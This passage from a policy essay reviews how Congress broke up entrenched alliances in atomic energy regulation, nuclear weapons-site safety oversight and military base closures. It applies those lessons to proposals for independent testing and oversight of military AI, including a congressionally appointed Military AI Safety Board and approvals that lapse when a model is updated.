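Another prediction concerns the fourth premise. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects that the full D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. If the court agrees by the end of June 2027 to rehear the case, the courts will look like a somewhat stronger check on how the Pentagon treats its suppliers, but not on the safety of what it buys.

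The last row of the table is probably the best test, though it will take the longest. One secretary's policy should end when a successor who disagrees takes over, but an iron triangle outlasts the people in office. If a new secretary asks for more testers and the committees and companies together block the request, the old pattern will have predicted the outcome for military AI fairly well.

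## Reforms that broke such alliances: atomic energy and base closures

A defense secretary could rebuild a testing office by memorandum, and the next could cut it again. Congress has made more lasting changes by altering who makes a decision or which of its committees oversees it. It used this approach on the agency that ran atomic energy and on the bargaining that kept unneeded military bases open, though neither reform has held up completely.

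### One agency, one committee

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of the country's nuclear weapons and materials. To oversee it, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with 18 members from both chambers. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes the joint committee as one of the most powerful in congressional history. It had sole charge of nuclear bills, both military and civilian. When the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill, its members negotiated the compromise. It saw secret data that other committees could not. From 1951, the AEC also had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave the committee time to block them.

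The joint committee mostly used these powers to expand the nuclear program rather than to oversee it strictly. In its early years it defended the AEC's budget against the appropriations committees, and once kept the Senate in session until dawn to do so. When Senator Stuart Symington joined the committee, he was shocked by how closely it worked with the AEC and the Pentagon.

In 1954 Congress told the AEC both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that one agency could not do both jobs while also running the weapons program. But the industry did not push the AEC to be lenient at first. Utilities were wary of the cost and the risk of accidents, so the AEC offered them research subsidies and free loans of fuel for seven years. Members of the joint committee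 wanted the government to build reactors itself if companies were too slow. The early AEC therefore looks more like an agency carrying out a promotional policy than one captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

The conflict between the two jobs showed in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the application was under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the group answer the safety questions before starting the reactor. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan.

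The joint committee protested angrily, partly because its chairman, Clinton Anderson, was in a bitter feud with Strauss. Anderson's staff considered moving safety to a separate agency but advised against it, because they thought few qualified people would want purely regulatory work. Anderson settled for smaller reforms that gave the expert panel a basis in law, required it to publish its reports on license applications, and required the AEC to hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms, so Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, which would have the government insure reactor owners for $500 million on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. Congress passed the package in 1957.

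Even a closed alliance could therefore produce safety rules when two of its members quarreled. The rules did not stop the Detroit reactor, where some of the fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

### Safety tests, a court and new critics

By the late 1960s utilities were ordering reactors much larger than any in operation. The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew by about 600 percent. Reactor experts worried most that a broken pipe would drain the cooling water and let the core melt. In a large reactor the containment building might not hold the molten fuel, so safety depended on an emergency system to flood the core with fresh water. The AEC was building a reactor to test such systems, but it diverted money from the project to fast breeder reactors.

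In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in the emergency supply. High steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real emergency systems would fail.

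The AEC nevertheless tried to keep the tests quiet, according to Walker and Wellock, because it feared licensing delays and losing support for the breeder. It even withheld the results from the joint committee, which had a legal right to be "fully and currently informed" but could make little use of that right without knowing what to ask for.

The news became public in 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a new group of critics, attacked the AEC's hurried interim rules for emergency cooling, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. That July, a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC was doing too little to assess the environmental effects of new plants, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission timeline. Public hearings on the cooling rules began in January 1972 and continued, with breaks, until July 1973. The joint committee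 could keep rival committees out of nuclear policy, but not judges, scientists and reporters. Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power as one of their main examples of how a policy monopoly collapses.

### Splitting promotion from regulation

The oil embargo of 1973 gave the final push to splitting the AEC. President Nixon wanted a single agency to develop new sources of energy, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious place to start. That left open where to put the AEC's regulators. Supporters of nuclear power hoped an independent regulator would win back public trust, while critics hoped it would be stricter, so both sides could support a split.

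President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, which split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in two (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing and inspection of civilian reactors. Research and weapons production went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The joint committee lost its power in stages. In 1974 the House assigned review of civilian nuclear programs to another committee. Two years later the advocacy group Common Cause called the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." By then the committee's members disagreed about its purpose, and some wanted it to cover all forms of energy. The House took away its legislative role in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year. The reform had now separated promoting reactors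 from judging their safety and ended the agency's tie to a single friendly committee.

The effect on safety is hard to measure. Reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, but the new regulator probably had little to do with it, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising. Better evidence is that the NRC was willing to shut down reactors. In March 1979 it ordered five to shut down because of an error in calculating whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

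### Did the old habits return?

Skeptics can argue that the industry lost one friendly regulator and later gained another. Much of the NRC's first staff came from the AEC. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook. Since 1990 the NRC has had to recover most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, which gives them a reason to complain about its size. Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the NRC, later wrote in a book that in 1998 he had threatened to cut its budget by about a third unless it became less burdensome.

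The most damaging case is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the owner, FirstEnergy, to shut the reactor by the end of the year and look for cracks. FirstEnergy argued for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information.

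There is evidence that this one decision shifted toward the company and that the company acted to cause the shift. But Carpenter and Moss require a repeated pattern, and the NRC has also imposed expensive changes on the industry, especially after Three Mile Island. Its record before 2025 fits occasional weak capture better than a full return to the AEC.

The pressure since 2025 has come mainly from the White House and the Energy Department. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and set deadlines for licensing decisions, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. That summer House Democrats wrote to the Energy Department about reports that a staff member it had sent to the NRC expected what he called a "rubber stamp" for certain reactor projects. According to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025), the letter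 also alleged that Energy Department staff had helped push out senior NRC officials. If these reports are right, the department that inherited the AEC's promotional work was directing the regulator that Congress had separated from that work.

By September 2026 the NRC was revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. One proposal would remove the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and rely on fixed thresholds instead. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for the scientific basis of the change and any written dissents by NRC staff. They also said they supported efficient regulation. Some of the old rules may well cost more than they are worth, but when a regulator rewrites so many rules at once, under orders from a president who wants more reactors, outsiders will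 struggle to tell which changes its experts would have chosen.

The NRC still has its legal powers, including the power to refuse a license. It also has all five commissioners again, since the Senate confirmed Douglas Weaver 71 to 29 in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025), Senator Sheldon Whitehouse urged the commissioners to resist pressure from the administration because the industry depends on a credible regulator.

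### A safety board for secret sites

The NRC did not get authority over the nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department continued to own them, hire the contractors who ran them and judge their safety, mostly in secret. In the 1980s, news reports described contaminated air, soil and water at these sites, and Congress investigated. It created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, as AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* recounts. The president fills the board's five seats with the Senate's consent.

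The board's main power is to investigate and publish what it finds. It can't license a plant, fine a contractor or order anyone to stop work. The law requires the energy secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, people and information it considers necessary. When it finds a serious problem, it can issue a public recommendation, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject. If the secretary accepts, the department has to produce a plan for carrying it out.

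This arrangement broke the department's monopoly on information about its own safety but left the decisions with the secretary. The arrangement has had some success. In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside to radiation more than a hundred times the department's guideline. The department accepted the recommendation, reduced the amount of plutonium at risk and strengthened the building. Ten years later the department rejected a recommendation about tritium, a radioactive gas, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The board could then only ask for yearly progress reports, and the department missed the one due in April 2026.

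Access first became a serious dispute in May 2018, when the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's contact with contractors. The deputy secretary's assurances at a public hearing did not satisfy the board, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The board was also divided, since its chairman had privately proposed abolishing it a year earlier. Congress strengthened the board's access rights in the defense act for 2020 and later told the department and the board to write down how they would work together. They signed an agreement in 2022.

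It held for about three years. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department had refused none of its requests in the previous six months. A year later the board (2026) listed eight refusals in six months and called its access problems the worst in its history. The department's nuclear weapons agency had shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call with its sites. The agency had also stopped sending certain reports from the Nevada test site, then resumed sending them with parts blacked out. At the Pantex plant in Texas, the board could not review the testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray electricity.

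The department said some of the material was internal or concerned facilities outside the board's authority. Officials need some room to discuss unfinished plans, but Congress left it to the board to judge what it needs, and several of the refusals ended access the board had had for years. The Nevada dispute was still unresolved in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on it.

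The board is poorly placed to contest the refusals. It fell to two members in January 2025 and to one, Patricia Lee, that October. The same 2020 act that strengthened its access barred most members from staying on after their terms, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes, so their seats stay empty until the president and the Senate fill them. Before Lee's last colleague left, GAO (2025) warned that the board can't issue recommendations or hold hearings with one member. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026). She can still write to Congress, which is how outsiders know about the refusals.

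Nobody has shown that contractors caused any of this, but members of Congress have begun to ask about their role. In August 2026 the department revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and weapons plants and canceled four more. In a November letter to the department's inspector general, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members asked whether contractor staff had proposed or drafted any of the new language.

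### Closing bases without choosing them

Military bases relied mainly on members of Congress and the towns they represented for protection, because the Pentagon often wanted to close bases and the big weapons makers had little at stake. In 1977, after years of complaints that presidents used closures to punish their opponents, Congress required advance notice and environmental studies before the Pentagon could close any base with at least 300 civilian jobs. The Pentagon closed no major bases in the next ten years.

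Suppose closing one base would save $50 million a year. Shared equally among the 435 House districts, that comes to about $115,000 each, too little for anyone to notice, but the district with the base may lose thousands of jobs. Its member will promise to support other members' bases if they support hers, and all the bases stay open. Now suppose Congress has to accept or reject 30 such closures together. The saving rises to about $3.4 million per district, and only about 30 members have a base to defend.

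Dick Armey, a Texas Republican who had taught economics, proposed handing the choice to a commission. The House rejected his plan by seven votes in 1987, but large budget deficits had made savings attractive, and Congress passed a version in 1988. In January 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney drew up a list of his own, and Democrats objected that it fell mainly on their districts. Congress responded with a stricter procedure:

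1. The Pentagon publishes its criteria and a plan of the forces it expects to need, and the secretary proposes a list of closures.
2. GAO checks the analysis, and an independent commission holds hearings. The commission can change the list where the secretary has departed substantially from the plan or the criteria.
3. The president accepts or rejects the whole list, and can send it back once.
4. The closures go ahead unless Congress passes a resolution rejecting all of them within 45 days.

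The last step matters most because it reverses what happens if Congress does nothing. Opponents must win a majority in both chambers, and two-thirds of each if the president vetoes their resolution. Members can also vote against the list to please their voters while knowing that it will survive. They never came close to stopping one:

| Round | Major closures | One-time cost | Savings per year | Vote to reject the list |
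|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16 | $2.7 billion | $1.0 billion | House, 43 to 381 |
| 1991 | 26 | $5.2 billion | $2.3 billion | House, 60 to 364 |
| 1993 | 28 | $7.6 billion | $2.7 billion | Senate, 12 to 83 |
| 1995 | 27 | $6.5 billion | $1.9 billion | House, 75 to 343 |
| 2005 | 24 | $35.1 billion | $4.0 billion | House, 85 to 324 |

The costs and savings are the Pentagon's own estimates. GAO has generally agreed that the savings are real but considers the figures imprecise. It objected, for example, that the Pentagon counted as savings the pay of service members who had only moved to other posts. Even if the true savings were half as large, the commissions would still have had a larger and clearer effect than anyone has shown for the atomic energy reforms, because they closed 121 major bases after a decade in which the Pentagon had closed none.

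### Why Congress stopped

President Clinton damaged trust in the process in 1995. He accepted the commission's list but tried to keep jobs at two large maintenance depots, in California and Texas, by having private companies do the work on the same sites. Both states mattered in the 1996 election. Republicans accused him of breaking the rules, and Congress refused his requests for more rounds until December 2001, when it approved one for 2005.

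The 2005 round was much more expensive. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld used it to rearrange forces as well as to get rid of property. The cost rose from the expected $21 billion to $35 billion, and GAO found that the projected savings over 20 years had fallen from about $36 billion to about $10 billion. The round cost almost nine years' worth of the savings it eventually produced, compared with less than three years' worth for the first four rounds together.

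The Obama administration began asking for new rounds of base closures in 2012, and the first Trump administration asked for one in 2017, when the Pentagon estimated that 19 percent of its base capacity was surplus. Congress refused every request. Members pointed to the costs of the 2005 round and questioned the estimate, which relied on a rough comparison with 1989. These objections were reasonable, but members also had an obvious interest in making them. Although the procedure spares them from choosing which bases to close, they must first vote to put all their own bases at risk.

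Skeptics can also point out that the lobbying continued. Towns hired consultants and retired officers to make their case to the Pentagon before it wrote its list, and then to the commission. In 2005 Senator John Thune of South Dakota fought to save Ellsworth Air Force Base, which he had told voters he was well placed to protect. The commission kept it open. It had a good reason, since it calculated that closing the base would save almost nothing, and it had to defend that reasoning in public. Local interests could still influence decisions, but they had to use evidence that rivals could check.

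### What the successes had in common

Both reforms had support from inside the alliances they broke. Many people who wanted more reactors also wanted a separate regulator, and the Pentagon wanted fewer bases. Outside critics exposed the AEC's failings, but they probably could not have split the agency on their own. The old arrangements had also become hard to defend, because nuclear power had lost public trust just as the country needed energy, and Congress was short of money in the late 1980s.

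Congress then gave an important decision to a body outside the alliance. The NRC could refuse a license regardless of what the Energy Department wanted, and the base closure commission's list took effect unless Congress stopped it. Congress also took control away from the committees that had protected the old system. It abolished one and, during each closure round, prevented the others from saving individual bases.

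The safety board had a public scandal and a strong law behind it, but it depended on the department for access and on the president and the Senate for members. When that help stopped, the board could not block anything. A few cases can't prove which of these conditions is essential, especially since each reform came at an unusually favorable time.

The Nunn-McCurdy law on weapons costs had fewer of them. Congress passed it in the early 1980s to make the Pentagon report when a weapon's price rose far above the plan. Since 2009, if the cost of each unit rises by 25 percent over the current estimate, or 50 percent over the original one, the Pentagon must also end the program unless it certifies, among other things, that the weapon is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. On paper this reverses the default, much as the base closure law did.

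But the Pentagon decides whether to make the exception, and the usual committees still control the money. GAO counted 74 breaches of the limits, in 47 programs, between 1997 and early 2011, and only a few of those programs ended because of a breach. In 2024 the estimated cost of Sentinel, a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing, reached about $141 billion, 81 percent above the earlier estimate. The Pentagon ordered a restructuring but certified that the program should continue, because it saw no cheaper way to replace its aging missiles. That decision may have been right, but no commission outside the department had to approve it.

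## Which reforms would fit military AI

Most documented disputes over weapons testing came from impatient services or control of the data. A reform for military AI should therefore protect testers from the buyer and give them access to the data before it addresses who hires whom. Few current proposals provide both protection and access.

### Proposals from auditors and advocates

One of three questions GAO raised for Congress in its June 2026 letter on DOT&E is whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier programs and others outside the rules for major programs, such as classified ones. Such a requirement would stop a service from avoiding DOT&E oversight by choosing the faster middle-tier route. But a wider mandate would achieve little without more staff. If DOT&E's list included all of the roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, it would grow from 173 programs to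 about 268. The office had 45 authorized civilian positions in January 2026, up from 30 after the 2025 cuts, so there would be about six programs per position, compared with about two before the cuts.

GAO also questioned whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing and the rank of its leaders. The August letter from Senator Warren's office quotes GAO's finding that the senior deputies had kept the office running through changes of administration and director. Restoring deputies of that rank would help testers argue with generals. But Hegseth abolished the posts by memorandum, so Congress would have to write them into law to prevent another memorandum from abolishing them again.

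The last question is whether a government-owned repository should hold digital test data, which a nonprofit contractor now manages. The two-month loss of access in 2025 happened because the Pentagon ordered the contractor to stop work, and a secretary could close a government repository just as easily. Congress would need to give DOT&E a legal right to the data as well as a new place to store it. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central repository of "test and evaluation assets," but those assets are facilities where the military could run tests, not test results.

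GAO's October recommendations were more modest. GAO asked CDAO to define the Responsible AI council's duties and address its staff shortage, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's older AI recommendations. These steps would make the Pentagon more careful internally, but CDAO would still both promote AI and oversee it. To separate the two jobs, Congress would have to move oversight to an office that does not answer to the under secretary who develops the technology.

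Toh and Ayoub's recommendations for the Brennan Center go further. They want DOT&E to test more AI programs, including semi-autonomous weapons, and want the Pentagon to negotiate enough data rights to audit commercial systems. They would allow waivers of the senior weapons review only in genuine emergencies and for a limited time. They would also consider extending the review to some semi-autonomous systems, which could include the Army's targeting tool once it was connected to a missile battery. President Trump rescinded the 2024 national security memorandum three months after they wrote, so their proposals for it are out of date, but Congress could still put similar risk rules into law.

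Each reform would weaken a different part of the alliance:

| Reform | Link it would cut | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-tier and classified programs in DOT&E's mandate | The buyer's choice of a route with fewer testers | GAO |
| Senior rank for DOT&E's deputies | The services' advantage of rank in disputes | GAO |
| Government-owned test data repository | Testers' reliance on an outside contract | GAO |
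| Data rights in AI contracts | Suppliers' control of information | Toh and Ayoub |
| Time limits on waivers | The Pentagon's power to exempt its own weapons | Toh and Ayoub |
| Technical experts employed by Congress | Committees' reliance on industry for advice | Toh and Ayoub |
| Stricter campaign finance and lobbying rules | Companies' money for committee members | Toh and Ayoub |
| Wider cooling-off periods | Later jobs and stock as a reward for leniency | Extension of current law |

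### Cooling-off periods for AI companies and investors

The one-year ban on taking pay from a contractor does not cover the engineers who judge the tests. It also does not bar pay from the contractor's investors, so an official who managed an Anduril contract could probably join a venture capital firm that owns a large part of Anduril.

Congress could close both gaps with a narrow rule. Anyone who tested or approved a company's AI product would have to wait two years before taking pay or stock from that company, or from any firm that owns more than 5 percent of it. An AI specialist has many other possible employers, so the rule would burden her fairly little.

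The Pentagon wants to loosen the existing limits on lobbying, arguing that they risk "reducing government access to the knowledge and expertise" of former officials, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. When it made a similar attempt in 2020, a spokeswoman said instead that the aim was to make the defense law consistent with the criminal law on lobbying, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon looks to undo parts of revolving door law* (2020). Both arguments are weak against a rule that applies only to a product the official has personally judged. But the evidence that waiting periods make officials stricter is thin, so this reform shouldn't come first.

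The Pentagon can also buy shares in its suppliers. It then profits when those shares rise, which gives it another reason to dislike bad test results. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense act would limit such investments, create a board to oversee them and require briefings to Congress.

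### The 2026 act and the bills for 2027

The 2026 defense act already requires the Pentagon to assess its AI models, but the process is slow and internal. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a team led by CDAO has until June 2027 to write an assessment framework and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. A model updated every four weeks would go through about 26 versions between the act's passage and the second deadline. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could miss a targeting tool that a few dozen officers use.

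The same act's AI Futures Steering Committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, but has no staff or budget of its own. The rule on weapons waivers is more useful. It requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, and to give its reasons and the waiver's expected duration in unclassified form. Basumallik and colleagues propose also requiring notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than planned.

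The House passed its 2027 defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (POGO, 2026). The Senate's version stalled on July 14, when a motion to take it up got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. No final text seems to have appeared by early December.

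The Senate draft is the stricter of the two on autonomous weapons. Besides writing the senior review into law, it would require systems to let operators intervene, keep records of how they selected targets and have manual fail-safes. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of this comes from a bill that two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on June 8, according to the Arms Control Association. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft, which is a good sign for its chances. But the draft doesn't address the directive's existing waivers, so the Pentagon might be able to keep using them.

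The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. It leaves most of the details to the Pentagon. Several other bills are pending, including Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons and Senator Peter Welch's bill for yearly reports on the risks of AI weapons.

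A reform can fail even when both chambers of Congress support it. In 2025 both chambers' bills included rules that would have helped the military repair its own equipment, but negotiators removed them all from the final act. POGO's *Weekly Spotlight* (2025) blamed industry lobbyists. POGO is not a neutral source, since it had campaigned for the rules, but their removal from a text that both chambers had broadly supported suggests that someone preferred to fight them out of public view.

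The Senate draft would also repeal the requirement for GAO to review missile defense programs, according to the table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Those programs include Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that will rely on AI to detect and counter threats. GAO could still review these programs if a committee asked.

### A board for military AI

None of these measures would create a permanent body outside the Pentagon that could run its own tests of military AI. The closest existing model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but it has lost most of its members and some of its access. A new board would need better protection against both losses.

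Suppose Congress creates a five-member Military AI Safety Board. The two party leaders in each chamber appoint one member apiece, and those four choose the fifth, who serves as chair. Members serve six-year terms and stay on until their successors arrive, and any three members can act. The board has about 40 staff with security clearances, and Congress funds it from the legislative branch's budget.

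This way of choosing members limits the board to investigating and reporting. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people appointed by Congress may do both but may not enforce the law. A board with power to block a weapon would need members chosen by the president or his officials, and a president could then leave its seats empty. This design gives up the power to block so that a president can't do that.

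The board would oversee AI that selects, recommends or attacks targets. It could run any version of a model on government computers, see the raw test data and receive incident reports at the same time as the Pentagon. Its recommendations would be public, with a classified annex where necessary. The defense secretary would have 45 days to accept or reject each one in writing, with reasons.

Congress could add a separate rule under which approval of an AI system applies only to the version that passed its tests. If the model changed, the new version would have to pass too, or the military would have to return to the earlier one. The secretary could grant an exception by signing it and notifying Congress. DOT&E, which is part of the executive branch, would enforce the rule. The rule would share the best feature of the base closure law, because the safer choice would stay in place if no one acted.

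The board does fairly well on the four tests of independence. It answers to congressional leaders rather than the Pentagon, and it is less likely to become an ally of the armed services committees because they don't choose its members. It has a legal right to the data but depends on the Pentagon to honor that right. Congress can cut its staff or budget, but the buyers can't. It can publish its findings but not block a weapon. It would work much like the GAO, except that it could also run its own tests.

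### When an update changes the model

The hardest case for any approval system is a model that changes after it passes. Suppose the Army's targeting tool passes its tests in January, when it mislabels two of every 1,000 pictures of buses as missile launchers. The vendor updates the model every four weeks, and the March version finds more real launchers but mislabels six of every 1,000 bus pictures. Its overall accuracy is higher, so the vendor considers it an improvement.

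Under Trump's June memorandum, the vendor would need government approval for a substantial change, but officials who look only at the overall score would probably grant it. The board would test every version on its own set of pictures, which the vendor has never seen.

A larger set makes the change much easier to detect. With 1,000 pictures of buses, the staff should expect about two mistakes from the old version and six from the new one, and an alarm set at six mistakes will catch the change only about 55 percent of the time. With 5,000 pictures, they should expect about ten mistakes from the old version and 30 from the new one, and an alarm set at 18 will catch the change about 99 percent of the time. In both cases, the alarm would go off less than 2 percent of the time if the model had not become worse.

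The staff warn the Army and DOT&E the next day. Under the version rule, the Army goes back to the February model unless the secretary signs an exception. He might reasonably sign if enemy launchers are killing soldiers every day, because finding more of them could be worth the extra mistakes, provided officers know to check for buses. The rule ensures that somebody makes this choice knowingly and signs for it.

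Without the version rule, the board could only make a recommendation. The secretary would have 45 days to reply, and the April update would replace the faulty version before his reply was due. The board should therefore use formal recommendations for lasting problems, such as the way the Army accepts updates, and send warnings about a single version directly to the program office, which would have three days to reply.

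A model can also start to fail without an update, because conditions have changed. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 press report that Maven's tools correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. In a 2021 test, an Air Force system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time because the pictures came from a different angle than its training images. Current models are probably much better, but any model can encounter conditions its developers left out. The board's test pictures will have gaps too, so it would need the incident reports. When an officer reports that the tool has marked a bus in a dust storm, the staff can add dust storms to the test and check every later version for that fault.

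### Objections to outside review

In a war, a delay of a few weeks can lead to deaths, and Hegseth has used this argument for speed in general. The design avoids most of the delay because a prepared test takes hours, the older version stays in use meanwhile, and the secretary can make an exception the same day. Quick reporting of faults is also more valuable in a war. In 2003, ten days passed between the Patriot battery's attack on the British jet and the one that killed the American pilot. Program staff would still have to spend time answering the board's questions, and a mistaken warning could make soldiers distrust a good tool.

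The details of a fault should stay in the classified annex, because publishing them could show an enemy how to fool the system. That risk is a weaker reason to have no board, because the nuclear safety board has published findings about weapons plants for decades. Secrecy also weakens the other checks. Courts rarely examine the conduct of war, and Toh and Ayoub point out that the public is usually the last to learn when such systems fail. The board's need for clearances is a bigger practical problem, because the executive branch grants them and could do so slowly. Congress could set a deadline for granting them and let the board borrow people who already have clearances, such as former DOT&E staff.

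The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, according to figures cited in GAO's April audit, and they pay far more than the government. But the board wouldn't need many people for its core work. If it covered 30 high-risk systems with 13 updates a year each, it would run 390 tests a year. At two working days per test, that would take about four full-time people. A deeper annual study of each system, at 60 days per study, would take about eight more.

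Some of those people would come from the companies and later return to them. The board could keep them away from their former employers' products, and the two-year rule on pay and stock would apply after they left. They might still think like the industry, as Kwak would expect, so the board should also hire testers from aviation and medicine. Relying on the companies would be worse. The Pentagon has already used Scale AI, one of its vendors, to develop a framework for testing military language models, and industry leaders have urged it to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. Boeing had similar freedom under the Federal Aviation Administration, and experts think this contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

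The board can measure how often a tool mistakes a bus for a launcher by running it. Vendors will object that their models are trade secrets, but this test doesn't require seeing their code. The board should run the test on government computers, because a vendor that saw the test pictures could train the next version on them. This should be fairly easy for models on the Pentagon's own classified networks. The objection is stronger when the board needs to find out why a model fails, because that may require its training data. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would at least make contractors justify their restrictions on technical data. A lab with many civilian customers might give up military work rather than accept these terms, but that would be less likely if its rivals faced the same ones.

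Inspection can expose problems that the military can then fix quickly. In September 2025 an Army memo reported "critical deficiencies" in an AI-enabled communications system built by Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others. The Army could not control what users did or saw in it. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

The most serious objection is that a hostile president, though unable to leave the board's seats empty or cut its budget, could make it useless by ordering the Pentagon to refuse it data, as the Energy Department has done to the nuclear safety board. A general duty to cooperate would not be enough to prevent this. The 2026 act told the defense secretary to request sufficient money for DOT&E, yet the next budget request proposed to cut the office's funds by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress could instead set exact requirements, which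 are harder to evade, such as a minimum of, say, 90 civilian positions at DOT&E. It could also withhold money from any AI program that denies the board access, as it already does to enforce smaller demands. The Senate's 2027 draft would hold back some funds until the Pentagon reports on its software acquisition pathway, and would limit the travel budget of the under secretary for research and engineering.

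### What Congress can do without the president

Congress can't enact any of these laws alone, because a bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. On its own, it can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, request GAO audits, hire technical staff for its committees and refuse to confirm nominees. The defense act gives it more power than most bills do, since presidents nearly always sign it. When Trump vetoed the 2021 act, Congress overrode him.

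Congress could use that act to widen DOT&E's mandate, restore its senior posts, extend the cooling-off rules, require data rights in contracts and create the board. It would then depend on the executive branch to hire the testers, grant the clearances, hand over the data and enforce the contracts. The charter for the Responsible AI council needs no law, but the officials who write it will decide how strong it is.

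Past reforms support these proposals to very different degrees:

| Rank | Reform for military AI | Closest precedent | Historical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval that lapses when a model changes | Base closure law | Strong: 121 major closures after a decade with none, but in a very different field |
| 2 | A wider mandate and minimum staff for DOT&E | DOT&E and the live-fire law | Fairly strong: more realistic tests and several redesigned weapons |
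| 3 | Moving AI oversight away from the officials who promote AI | Division of the Atomic Energy Commission | Moderate: the new regulator shut reactors down, but some old habits returned |
| 4 | The Military AI Safety Board | Nuclear facilities safety board | Mixed: real repairs at Los Alamos, then refusals and empty seats |
| 5 | Longer cooling-off periods | Existing lobbying limits | Weak: connections lose value with time, but little is known about conduct in office |
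| 6 | More reports and notices to Congress | Nunn-McCurdy law | Weak: 74 breaches and only a few canceled programs |

The reforms would rank differently if relevance counted for more. A base closes once, whereas a secretary would have to decide on a new model version every few weeks and might sign exceptions out of habit. DOT&E built its record on testing weapons, it already has the legal powers, and Congress could restore its staff faster than it could set up a new body. If Congress can pass only one of these reforms, the second is the safest choice.
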